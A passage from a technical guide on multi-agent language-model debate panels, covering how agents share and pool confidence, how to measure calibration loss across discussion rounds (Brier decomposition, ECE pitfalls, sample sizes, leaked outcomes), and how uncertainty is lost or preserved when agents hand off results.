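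Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing confidence had no significant effect on accuracy in their logic puzzles. Lin and Hooi's prompt told agents to pay special attention to the scores, which may have helped, and their models were already old by late 2026. Zhu and colleagues trained small models with a reward for calibrated confidence. Averaged over six benchmarks, this made debates more accurate than similar training without that reward, by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the builder can't calibrate the confidence scores on past questions, it is safer to leave them out of the messages and use them only for pooling.

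Agents also don't need to hear from every peer. *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets each agent read only the peers that a formula rates as most useful to it. The formula favours peers with stronger underlying models, higher average confidence, different views and more past participation. To stop overconfident agents from dominating, the system caps first-round confidence at 0.8. It cut the text that agents had to read by up to 71% and was more accurate than the alternatives, although most of the tests used only 100 questions per benchmark. The cap is useful for limiting influence, but the builder should pool the original numbers, because the cap removes the difference between 0.80 and 0.99.

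Assigning agents to opposite sides is a bad idea when the goal is a correct answer. In Lin and Hooi's comparison, a method that forces one agent to oppose the other averaged 68.5% accuracy, about 4 points below ordinary debate. The opposing agent gave wrong answers even to questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

### Hold one exchange and take the final probabilities in private

One exchange is a sensible default. A second exchange worsened InfoDelphi's Brier score from 0.178 to 0.196. Repeated runs varied enough that this difference may be noise, but the second exchange clearly wasn't worth running. Lin and Hooi found that accuracy usually peaked within two or three rounds and then stayed flat or fell.

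Some systems choose when to stop a discussion based on the agents' answers. *HCP-MAD* (2026) has two different models debate until they agree, keep switching to each other's answers, or repeat the same disagreement. In the last two cases it sends the question to another procedure. Adding more debaters gave similar accuracy but cost much more. Stopping at agreement saves money, but the vote share is then always 100%, so it can't be used as the panel's confidence. For event forecasts, a better reason to continue is that an agent has named a fact that somebody can look up.

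The builder also has to choose whether agents reply in turn or all at once. Lin and Hooi found that accuracy differed by at most 1.4 points between the two. Simultaneous replies are faster, and they make the record easier to interpret because every agent revises after seeing the same first-round material.

After the exchange, each agent should give its new probability in a field that the others never see. Qian used a similar design, in which each agent wrote a reply, rated its agreement with its peer and chose an option at every turn, but the system passed on only the reply. In two-agent debates, agents switched options in only about 4% to 5% of turns, although the prompt's tone changed how much agreement they expressed. Inferring their final judgments from the transcript would often have given wrong results.

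The final prompt should be neutral and ask about the same claim as the first one. It also helps to ask which new fact or argument caused any change. A revision from 60% to 80% that cites a court filing deserves more trust than one that cites the other agents' agreement.

### Pool by formula

For event forecasts, the builder can apply the pooling rules described earlier to the final private probabilities. Schneider and Schramm took the median. InfoDelphi scored 0.178 with its extra weight on extreme forecasts and 0.196 with equal weights, though noise could again explain much of that difference. The weighting may also amplify overconfidence. On average, the agents gave an 86% probability to the outcome they each favoured, but the outcome the panel favoured happened 77.9% of the time.

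A builder who uses an extremizing factor should fit it to the probabilities agents give after the discussion. Agents that have exchanged reasons share more evidence than before, so a factor fitted to their first-round forecasts will probably be too high.

Having a language model read the discussion and decide the result may give worse results than taking a vote. In Lin and Hooi's comparison, a method that had GPT-4o-mini summarize the discussion and decide the answer averaged 70.2%, while ordinary debate followed by a vote averaged 72.7%. The methods differed in other ways too, so the summarizer may not be the only cause of the gap.

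### Combining both rounds: Confidence Composition

For questions with known answers, Elahi and colleagues propose a formula that uses each agent's answers before and after a single exchange of reasons. They tested it on 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, six pairs on each of the five benchmarks in the table of F1 changes. They measured confidence both from token probabilities and by asking the models to state it, and calibrated every score on separate questions before combining the scores.

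The method begins with a gate that replaces an agent's first answer with its revised one only if the agent's log odds rise by more than a threshold, which the method learns from the separate questions. Suppose an agent first answers A with a confidence of 0.70 and then B with 0.78. Its log odds rise from 0.85 to 1.27, a gain of 0.42. The method keeps B at 0.78 if the threshold is 0.3, but keeps A at 0.70 if the threshold is 0.5.

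The system then combines the two agents' surviving log odds, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, using a discount w:

log odds if the agents agree = w(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

log odds if they disagree = w|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|

When the agents disagree, the system gives the more confident agent's answer. A discount of 1 treats the agents as independent, and a lower value accounts for evidence and errors they share.

Suppose the agents agree, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.70. Their log odds are 1.386 and 0.847, which add up to 2.234, or a probability of 0.90. Multiplying the total by w = 0.65 lowers it to 1.452, or a probability of 0.81.

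Elahi and colleagues fitted w separately for each pair, each kind of confidence and two versions of the method, 120 settings in all. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of them, with a median of 0.65. The discount cut the average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It left the ranking of answers almost unchanged, as expected when all the log odds are multiplied by the same number.

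Discounting the summed log odds to account for dependence between agents can still produce a result more extreme than their average. For two agreeing agents, the sum of the log odds is twice their mean, so multiplying the sum by w = 0.65 is the same as multiplying the mean by 1.3. In the example, the logarithmic pool of 0.80 and 0.70 is 0.753, and the discounted result is 0.81. The result would be less extreme than the logarithmic pool only if w were below 0.5.

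The median w is therefore equivalent to an extremizing factor d of 1.3, close to the theoretical 1.29 for two agents. This match doesn't confirm either number, because the theoretical factor guards against the worst case for calibrated agents that estimate a quantity, whereas w is the best fit for answers that have passed through a debate and a gate. The gate probably lowers w. If the threshold is zero or higher, an agent whose confidence drops after a good objection keeps its old, higher confidence, so the remaining confidences are too high on average and a lower w fits them better. The value also doesn't carry over to larger panels, since a w of 0.65 with three agreeing agents would mean d = 1.95.

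The benefit looks different depending on the measure. These averages over the five benchmarks use token probabilities:

| Source of the final confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after debate on every question | 0.029 | 0.221 |
| One agent after debate only on disagreement | 0.062 | 0.213 |
| Gate and sum, no discount | 0.100 | 0.215 |
| Gate and sum, with discount | 0.055 | 0.206 |

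Reporting one agent's calibrated confidence after a full debate gives the lowest ECE, but the discounted sum has the best Brier score because it separates right answers from wrong ones better. Elahi and colleagues measured this separation directly by having each system withhold its least confident answers and averaging the accuracy of the rest over every possible cutoff. On this measure, the method with the gate and the sum scored a median of 2.4 points higher with token probabilities, and 2.2 points higher with stated confidence, than holding a debate only when the agents disagree. The answers themselves were only about a point more accurate than the better agent's alone.

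The debate may have contributed little to this. When Elahi and colleagues combined the first-round answers without any discussion, the result with token probabilities was only 0.08 points worse at the median, which was not statistically significant. With stated confidence, it was 0.45 points worse, a statistically significant difference. Leaving out the sum and reporting the more confident agent after the gate worsened the results much more, by 4.1 and 2.1 points. A builder can therefore try combining first-round answers before adding a discussion.

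The study covers small open models, with two agents and one round. Stronger models may share more errors, which would call for a lower w, or may state more accurate confidence after an objection. With a few hundred questions with known answers, the builder can fit w in the same way as a slope for the log odds, with no intercept.

### When both agents may be wrong

The disagreement formula assumes that exactly one agent is right. That is true of yes-or-no questions. If one agent gives "yes" 0.80 and the other gives "no" 0.70, independent errors imply that "yes" is right with probability

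0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and the formula gives the same number. With w = 0.65 it gives 0.59.

But MMLU questions have four options, and the two stance benchmarks have three. Suppose two agents choose different options out of four, with confidences of 40% and 35%, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. Both agents are wrong fairly often, and the more confident one is right only 36% of the time. The undiscounted formula gives 55%, which is higher than either agent's confidence. No discount can fix this, because the formula never gives less than 50% when agents disagree.

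The agreement formula has a similar flaw. If two independent agents choose the same option out of four, each with a confidence of 0.40, that option should become more likely, because two wrong agents would usually have chosen different ones. Its probability should rise to 57% under the same assumptions. The formula instead lowers it to 31%, because it treats any confidence below 50% as evidence against the answer.

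Elahi and colleagues' results partly fit this analysis. After the discount, MMLU had the highest ECE of the five benchmarks with token probabilities, at 0.092. But it had only 195 questions for fitting, and EZStance, which has three options, had the lowest ECE. With more than two options, pooling the agents' probabilities for every option is safer because it allows for the chance that both agents' favourites are wrong.

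### A supervisor that looks things up

Combining forecasts with a formula can't settle which of two agents has its facts right. In Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster, a supervisor agent searches for facts to resolve conflicts among ten forecasts, such as a disagreement over a base rate. The supervisor then makes a new forecast and rates its confidence in it as high, medium or low. The new forecast replaces the mean of the ten only if that confidence is high.

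Alur and colleagues compared it with simpler supervisors on ForecastBench questions about future events.

| How the system combines ten forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches, used only when highly confident | 0.1125 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that only reads the ten forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that must choose one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1199 |

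Both supervisors that couldn't search did worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues found, from the models' reasoning, that the models gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. The successful supervisor was the only version that searched and the only one that left the mean alone when it was unsure, so the test doesn't show which of the two helped it more.

Its lead over the mean is also small, at 0.0015, and has no reported significance test. Alur and colleagues report two scores for a single randomly chosen forecast on this benchmark, 0.1182 and 0.1199, which differ by 0.0017. Single forecasts vary more than means of ten, so the lead may still be real. But the complete system and the extremized mean both score 0.1076. If those are separate results, the supervisor did not improve the score once the system had corrected for hedging.

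In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a version of the AIA Forecaster limited to a fixed set of documents scored 0.247, worse than the 0.201 scored by a single agent with a simple prompt. This hints at how the system performs without search, but it is a poor test of the original, which depends on choosing its own searches.

A supervisor is worth trying when it can get information the agents didn't have and the plain mean of their forecasts remains the default. The builder should store the mean alongside every forecast that replaces it, and later compare both with the outcome to see whether the supervisor's changes helped.

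## Measuring calibration loss from round to round

A panel can lose calibration during a discussion even while its answers become more accurate. To detect this, a builder needs to record every round and separate the effect of discussion from that of simply reconsidering.

### What to log

The log should have one row for every question, agent and round. Each row holds the agent's answer, the probabilities it gave, and the method that produced them (a direct question, token probabilities or votes). It also holds the exact model version, the prompt, and the messages and documents the agent had read by then.

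The builder should give the pooled probability its own row in every round and store the outcomes separately, with the date each became known and a label that links questions about the same event.

The log should also record failed calls, because a placeholder forecast entered after a failure can look like caution. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran five panel designs on 100 event questions from Polymarket. Their software entered 50% whenever a run failed, which happened in six of 500 forecasts. They left those six out of the main scores and compared designs on the 94 questions that all five had answered.

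### Scores for each round

The simplest measure is mean confidence minus accuracy. If answers have an average confidence of 85% and 75% are right, the gap is +10 points, which indicates overconfidence. For event forecasts, errors on the two sides of 50% can cancel. The 95/5 agent in the opening example had an average forecast of 50%, and half the events happened, so the difference was zero. The builder should instead average the probability the agent gave to whichever outcome it thought more likely, then subtract the share of those outcomes that happened. For this agent, that is 95% minus 80%, a gap of 15 points.

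The builder also computes the Brier score, log loss and ECE for each round, and then fits a line on the log-odds scale:

logit P(true) = a + b·logit(p)

Here logit means log odds, and p is the stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 means overconfidence, because probabilities far from 50% are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means underconfidence. The 95/5 agent has a slope of 0.47 and the 60/40 agent a slope of 3.4. The same regression fits a correction to pooled forecasts, but here it is used only to diagnose miscalibration. The intercept matters too, because an agent that overstates the log odds of every answer by the same amount has a slope of 1 and a negative intercept.

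Plotting accuracy against confidence is also useful, because a fitted line can hide ranges where accuracy falls as confidence rises. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied agents that debated whether claims were supported by evidence. In the second round, answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, compared with about 58% for those at 0.9 or above. The agents' confidence in that round had a correlation of 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with being right.

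### Splitting the Brier score

The decomposition of the Brier score from the opening section is the work of the meteorologist Allan Murphy, and its derivation is short. Take a group of cases that all received the probability f, and suppose a fraction o of the claims turned out true. The group's mean squared error is

o(1−f)² + (1−o)f² = (f−o)² + o(1−o)

Now average over all the groups. If w is the share of cases in each group and ō is the overall fraction of true claims, the result is

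Brier score = Σ w(f−o)² − Σ w(o−ō)² + ō(1−ō)

In order, these are the calibration term (reliability in the opening section), the discrimination term (resolution) and the base-rate term (uncertainty). The base-rate term is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency. The split is exact when every case in a group has the same probability, but bins that mix different probabilities leave a small remainder.

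Calibration loss is the rise in the calibration term from one round to a later one. A negative value means that calibration improved.

For event forecasts, the base-rate term stays the same in every round because the agents' discussion doesn't affect what happens. For questions with known answers, the term changes whenever the agents' accuracy changes, so a builder has to check all three terms to see why the score changed.

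Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used this split to compare their five designs, all running Claude Opus 4.6 without web search. Three agents that forecast independently had a Brier score of 0.159, and three that criticized one another's forecasts and then revised their own scored 0.170. Both panels had a calibration term of 0.020, but the discrimination term was 0.110 for the independent agents and 0.100 for the debaters. If that difference is real, debate made the agents worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and recalibrating their probabilities afterwards could not fix that.

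The samples are too small to establish this. With 100 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster that used the whole range of probabilities would get a calibration term of about 0.017 by chance. The five designs' terms ran from 0.013 to 0.026, so they are weak evidence that any design was miscalibrated. Chance inflates the discrimination term by nearly as much, so the two errors mostly cancel in the Brier score.

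### A discussion that raises accuracy and worsens the score

Suppose agents answer 100 questions with 0.70 confidence in each answer, and 70 answers are right. After a discussion, their confidence is 0.90 on every question, and 74 answers are right.

| | Before | After | After, relabelled as 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0 | +0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.218 | 0.192 |
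| Calibration term | 0 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Discrimination term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-rate term | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Log loss | 0.611 | 0.677 | 0.573 |

The discussion raised the number of correct answers by four, which alone would have improved the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.192. But confidence rose by 20 points while accuracy rose by four, and the square of that 0.16 gap added 0.026 to the score, leaving it slightly worse than before the discussion. The same overconfidence added 0.104 to the log loss.

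This discussion improved accuracy but worsened the Brier score, which suggests keeping it and correcting the confidence afterwards, if the correction also holds on new questions. The calibration slope and intercept can't both be estimated here because every answer has the same confidence. With the intercept fixed at zero, the slope would fall from 1 to 0.48.

*Refine and Align* (2025) reports that adding debate rounds raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.146 to 0.188 on questions about images. ECE alone doesn't show whether such a rise came from higher confidence or lower accuracy, which call for different remedies.

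### Separating talk from second thoughts

Agents also change their answers and confidence when they reconsider alone. To isolate the effect of discussion, the builder reruns the same agents for the same number of rounds without letting them see one another's work. Both runs should start from the same stored first-round answers, use the same revision prompt, and show each agent its own previous answer. Only the discussion run adds messages from peers. Huang and colleagues used a matched run like this as an input to their calibration method.

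*The Cost of Consensus* shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can wrongly credit debate with gains that come from revision and voting. On 1,017 hard arithmetic problems, one Qwen2.5-7B agent answering in a single pass was right 25.6% of the time. Accuracy was 58.8% when ten agents debated and then voted, and 61.0% when ten agents revised their answers alone and then voted.

In another of the study's controls, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' reasoning about the same problem. These panels reached 63.2%. Debate did no better than this control, although the unrelated reasoning may have contained helpful arithmetic steps.

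We can also test calibration with the published figures if we treat vote share as the panel's confidence. The table shows average vote share minus accuracy, in percentage points, after three rounds.

| Model and benchmark | Revised alone | Debated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 12.0 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 15.0 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 5.5 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 16.3 | 34.6 |
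| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 6.9 | 21.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 18.8 | 21.5 |

Vote share overstated accuracy by more after debate in all six cases. Since the control agents had the same number of chances to revise, contact between agents is the likely cause. The models are small, and five of the six comparisons used only 100 questions each, so the sizes of the gaps are rough estimates. Shuffling the answer options, as the study did on the exam questions, is a good precaution in any such test because a shared preference for option A could otherwise look like agreement.

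The builder should score the agents and the pooled output separately, because one can improve while the other gets worse. On the arithmetic problems, debating Qwen agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers from round to round and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones. Although the agents were improving, their panel's vote still ended 2.2 points below the vote of agents that worked alone, probably because discussion made their errors more alike.

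To compare the two versions, the builder subtracts one score from the other on each question and averages the differences. This removes most of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. To get an interval, the builder resamples whole questions, as when comparing panels, keeping each question's agents, rounds and versions together in every draw. If the analysis includes a fitted correction, the builder must refit it in every draw. Lin and colleagues found that refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the fitted methods they studied most closely.

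Every round should also cover the same questions. When discussions stop as soon as agents agree, only contested questions reach the later rounds. Lin and colleagues met a similar problem when a single agent estimated its chance of success at each step of a task. The agent eventually succeeded on 65.7% of all 300 tasks, but on only two of the 15 that lasted six steps. When a discussion ends early, the builder can carry its final answers forward into the remaining rounds.

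### Why ECE misleads

Wide bins can make ECE too low because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 81% confidence and are right 91% of the time, while the other half have 89% confidence and are right 79% of the time. Every answer's confidence is 10 points off, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so its gap is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add any. With limited data, narrow bins can make ECE too high because each holds few cases. The paper's formula implies that once bins are narrow enough to show the error, quadrupling their number halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

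In a test on synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that ECE varied by up to 0.02 as the number of equal-width bins increased from 5 to 50. This variation was small compared with the test's total ECE of about 0.43, but it is half the increase that *Refine and Align* attributes to extra debate rounds.

Small samples also push ECE upward. Even if an agent is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in each bin will differ slightly from the stated probability, and ECE uses the absolute difference, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of about 0.07 with 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.02 with 2,000.

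This bias can change between rounds. If the 200 probabilities are spread out before a discussion and all equal 0.75 afterwards, the expected ECE of a calibrated agent falls from 0.07 to about 0.02. The discussion would appear to have improved calibration even though it only moved the answers into one bin. To check for this, the builder can repeatedly simulate outcomes, treating the stated probabilities as the true ones, and compute ECE for each simulation. An observed ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is higher than nearly all the simulated ones.

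ECE also gives a perfect score to an agent that always states the base rate, as the 50/50 agent did, and real systems can end up doing the same. Lin and colleagues asked a Llama-3.1-8B agent to estimate its chance of finishing simulated household tasks. Higher estimates tended to go with more failures, giving an AUROC of 0.293. A standard recalibration then replaced nearly all the estimates with 11%, the average success rate across the points where the agent gave one. ECE fell from 0.650 to 0.000, but AUROC rose only to 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

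Averaging over rounds can hide errors as well. In Lin and colleagues' other experiment, the agent's confidence was 16.6 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A correction fitted to all the steps together lowered overall ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gap at the sixth step grew to 41 points. The experiment followed one agent's steps, not rounds of discussion, but a correction fitted to all rounds together could fail in the same way.

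### Better estimates of calibration error

Two recent methods avoid bins. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on the reasoning in the worked example that calibration error is an agent's score minus the score it would get after the best possible relabelling of its probabilities. In that example, the error was 0.218 − 0.192 = 0.026. In real data nobody knows the best relabelling, so the builder fits one on some of the questions, scores it on the others, and rotates until every question has been used for scoring.

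This estimate tends to be too low, because an imperfect relabelling can't beat the best one on average. But fitting the relabelling and scoring it on the same questions tends to make the estimate too high. The basic method works for the Brier score and log loss. Berta and colleagues extend it to the absolute gap that ECE is meant to measure, and their version can also split the result into overconfidence and underconfidence. In tests where they knew the true error, their method was among the most accurate of 17 for yes-or-no outcomes.

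Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose a measure that needs no fitting. The builder sorts the questions by stated probability and takes each one's outcome (1 or 0) minus its probability. Multiplying each of these errors by the next one in the list, adding up the products and dividing by the number of questions gives

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

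If the agent is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated, so their products average zero. If answers rated 0.90 are right only 74% of the time, the errors average −0.16 and the products average about 0.026. The measure therefore estimates Murphy's calibration term, and its average never exceeds the true value.

The estimate can miss errors that change direction between nearly equal probabilities, such as when an agent is too high at 70.1% and too low at 70.2%. No method can rule out such patterns from a limited sample, but they seem unlikely in practice. Agents that state round numbers cause a more common problem. The basic formula assumes that no two probabilities are equal, so the builder would need the paper's version for ties. The paper's accuracy guarantee is also loose. With 1,000 questions, it puts the estimate within about 0.1 of its expected value, although the typical error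 would be under 0.01 for calibrated answers rated 70%.

Builders who still want an ECE can choose the number of bins automatically. The method in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the most confident answers were less accurate. On a curve like that, the method would stop early, and the resulting wide bins could hide the drop in accuracy.

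The builder should use the chosen method in every round, with the same split of questions for fitting and scoring. Calibration loss is a difference between two estimates, so changing the method could produce an apparent loss even if calibration hasn't changed.

### How many questions the test needs

For a paired comparison, the number of questions is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores on each question, and δ is the smallest average change worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that a real change of size δ would produce a significant result four times out of five.

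Suppose the builder wants to detect a change of 0.02 in log loss and s is 0.237, the value in one of Schneider and Schramm's panels. Then n = 7.84 × 140.4, or about 1,100 questions. Halving δ would quadruple n. In their other panels s ranged from 0.117 to 0.308, which would require from 270 to 1,860 questions, so a pilot run is worth doing just to estimate s.

Testing more designs at once also requires more questions. With ten comparisons, a cautious significance threshold is 0.005, which raises the number of questions needed from 1,100 to about 1,870. None of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's ten comparisons met that threshold. They estimate that confirming the difference between the independent agents and the debaters would take roughly 1,900 to 2,500 questions, assuming the true difference is as large as the one they observed. That assumption is risky because small samples often exaggerate the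 differences that attract attention. It is safer to set δ to the smallest change that would affect the decision to hold discussions.

These numbers apply to changes in a score. The calibration term is noisier, so it makes sense to use log loss or the Brier score as the main test and the split to explain the result.

### Leaked outcomes, related questions and model updates

In a backtest, agents forecast events whose outcomes the builder already knows but the agents should not. The outcomes can leak through a model's training data or search. Alur and colleagues describe a July 2024 forecast of whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December. Even with a date filter, a harmless search for an analysis of Google's share price could return an article that gives the answer, because pages often change after publication.

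An estimated 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results leaked later information. A language model screened the results for leaks, but a hand check of 502 search records found that only 16 of the 81 it had flagged contained leaks, and that it had missed nine others that did. The leaks had a tiny effect on the forecaster's average score. Even replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

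Leaks could matter more when a builder compares rounds, because a discussion spreads them. If 1.65% of results leak at random and an agent reads ten, it has a 15% chance of seeing a leak. Three agents that pool what they read have a 39% chance. Real leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower both figures, but the builder would still credit the discussion for passing on a leaked answer. The safest test uses questions that are still open when the agents forecast them. In a backtest, every event should have resolved after every panel model's training cutoff. The builder should also remove a suspect question from all rounds and both versions.

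Related questions make a sample look larger than it is. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov excluded markets that belonged to a set in which only one outcome could happen, such as one market for each candidate in an election. A builder who keeps such questions should resample whole events instead of single questions, and can apply the formula for the effective number of agents to questions to estimate how many independent questions the sample is equivalent to. If 1,100 questions come in groups of five, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 370 independent questions.

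A model update partway through a test can be mistaken for an effect of discussion. When Lin and colleagues gave the same 300 questions and prompts to Qwen2.5-32B and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini succeeded more often (71.7% against 65.7%). But its ECE was also higher (0.248 against 0.125), and it was overconfident at the first step, where Qwen had been underconfident. A builder who had switched from Qwen to Gemini between the control run and the discussion would have seen accuracy and overconfidence rise together, and might have attributed both changes to the discussion.

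To prevent this, the builder should use the same model version for the whole test and alternate the discussion and control runs, so that any hidden change affects both. After an update, the builder has to start the measurements again, with questions about newer events if the new model's training data runs later.

### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises but the Brier score or log loss worsens | Confidence rose more than accuracy | Compare the calibration term in each round, and the score after a correction fitted on other questions |
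| The calibration term is steady but the discrimination term falls | Agents moved toward one view and lost useful differences between cases | Compare AUROC and the spread of probabilities in each round |
| Scores improve as much without contact as with it | Agents gained from revising their work | Let agents revise alone and compare the cost |
| Vote share rises but accuracy doesn't | Agents copied one another | Compare vote share minus accuracy with the no-contact run |
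| Agents improve but the pooled output doesn't | The agents' errors became more alike | Compute error correlations before and after discussion |
| Slope b is near 1 for the agents but below 1 for the pooled output | The extremizing factor is too high | Refit the factor on probabilities from after the discussion |
| ECE falls but the Brier score doesn't improve | Probabilities gathered near the base rate or in fewer bins | Check AUROC, and simulate a calibrated agent with the same probabilities |
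| Later rounds look much worse than earlier ones | Only hard questions reached the later rounds | Score the same questions in every round |
| Discussion helps in backtests but not on open questions | Outcomes leaked and agents passed them on | Search the log for documents from after the forecast date |
| Confidence or accuracy jumps on a particular date | The provider updated the model | Split the results by model version and repeat the control run |

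## Carrying the uncertainty into the final answer

Even when a panel's pooled estimate is a well-calibrated 70%, the final answer can mislead the user, because another model usually combines that estimate with other results and writes the answer.

### How a hand-off loses doubt

*Lost in Communication* (ICML 2026) isolates this step by having a subagent answer a question and an orchestrator relay the reply. The study measured each agent's uncertainty with four standard estimators, using three open-weight models and tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the relayed content was held fixed.

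The likely reason is that such estimators measure a model's confidence in its own output. Suppose a subagent is uncertain whether a date is 1912 or 1921 and answers 1912. The orchestrator only has to copy the date from its prompt, so its token probabilities will be close to 100%, and ten samples will all give 1912. Both results reflect how reliably the orchestrator copies the date, not how likely the date is to be right. Measuring the orchestrator can't recover the subagent's uncertainty, so the system has to pass it on explicitly.

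Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, attribute the loss of uncertainty to the interfaces between agents. A search tool accepts a query and a database accepts a value, so a near-tie between two options produces the same call as a confident choice. In their tests, adding an uncertainty signal to the hand-off reduced overconfidence in every receiving model. They doubt that a single number is enough, because a confidence of 60% could reflect conflicting sources or an ambiguous question, which require different next steps. They propose passing on part of the sending model's internal state. Few commercial models allow that, so most builders will have to use a number and a short reason instead.

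Sending the evidence behind a judgment can improve the final answer. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents sent their orchestrator a summary of their progress, a request and supporting evidence. Removing the evidence lowered the success rate most, though each version ran only twice. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent had an order's requirements, another had the product's specifications, and the task was to decide whether the two matched. Pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. Two of the three models tested had stated exactly the right probability for what each agent knew, so the loss came from sending only numbers, as with the two coins earlier. When three agents had independent sensor readings, the same two models' probabilities were enough to recover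 the exact answer.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* found that agents did better when they exchanged calibrated probabilities than when they exchanged only their chosen actions, but that biased probabilities could eliminate this advantage. The builder should therefore correct a subagent's confidence before passing it to the orchestrator.

How much of a message is lost also depends on what each agent does to it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), strong models relayed a brief through six hand-offs almost intact, and the small loss occurred when an agent first put the brief into the message format. Agents that transform the content are riskier. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted false facts at the start of a pipeline that turned figures into calculations and then into prose. The chance that an error escaped detection was 24.6% at the first hand-off and 48.3%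 at the second. It is safest to have ordinary software copy the probability from stage to stage in its own field, while the language models write only the text around it.

### Following uncertainty through a chain of steps

An agent that works through many steps can be unsure early on and sure at the end, because each step takes the earlier ones as given. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainty of all N steps into one score:

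U = √[ (1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)² ]

Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, computed from the token probabilities of its reasoning and action. The weight Wᵢ depends on how far the work has drifted from the question and how far an action's result is from what the agent was trying to do. A small statistical model trained on human-labelled examples turns these distances into weights by estimating whether the agent is on course, somewhat off course or far off course.

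If three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the last step alone gives 0.1, while SAUP's formula with equal weights gives 0.54. Raising the middle step's weight to 2 increases the score to 1.05. A score above 1 can't be a probability, so SAUP scores can be used to rank answers by risk but don't give the probability that each one is right.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, using questions with known answers. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated facts, its AUROC was 0.78 to 0.81. The best single-step method scored 0.60 to 0.71, and the formula with equal weights scored 0.58 to 0.72, so the learned weights account for most of the gain. But that test had only 229 questions. On HotpotQA, a larger set that requires combining facts from several pages, SAUP scored 0.778 with GPT-4o, slightly below the 0.781 from a plain average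 over the steps.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, object that SAUP needs labelled examples from the kind of task it will be used on. Their method needs none. It splits a step's uncertainty in two:

total uncertainty = uncertainty given the earlier steps + uncertainty inherited from them

Suppose an agent chooses between two search queries with equal probability, and one query always leads it to answer "yes" and the other "no". By the last step the agent is certain of its answer, so the first term is zero. Across repeated runs, though, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the answer has an entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) of ln 2, or about 0.69. All of that uncertainty is inherited from the choice of query and is captured by the second term, which is the mutual information between the current decision and the earlier ones.

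Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would mean exploring every path the agent could have taken. UProp samples ten complete runs, with ten possible decisions at each step, and estimates that a step inherits more uncertainty when the alternatives to the previous decision differed more from the one the agent chose. Across five models, its average AUROC was 0.771 on tasks in a Linux system and 0.628 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.748 and 0.593 for the best alternative on each. Leaving out the inherited uncertainty lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points. UProp's gains over simpler methods are modest for a method that needs a hundred sampled decisions per step.

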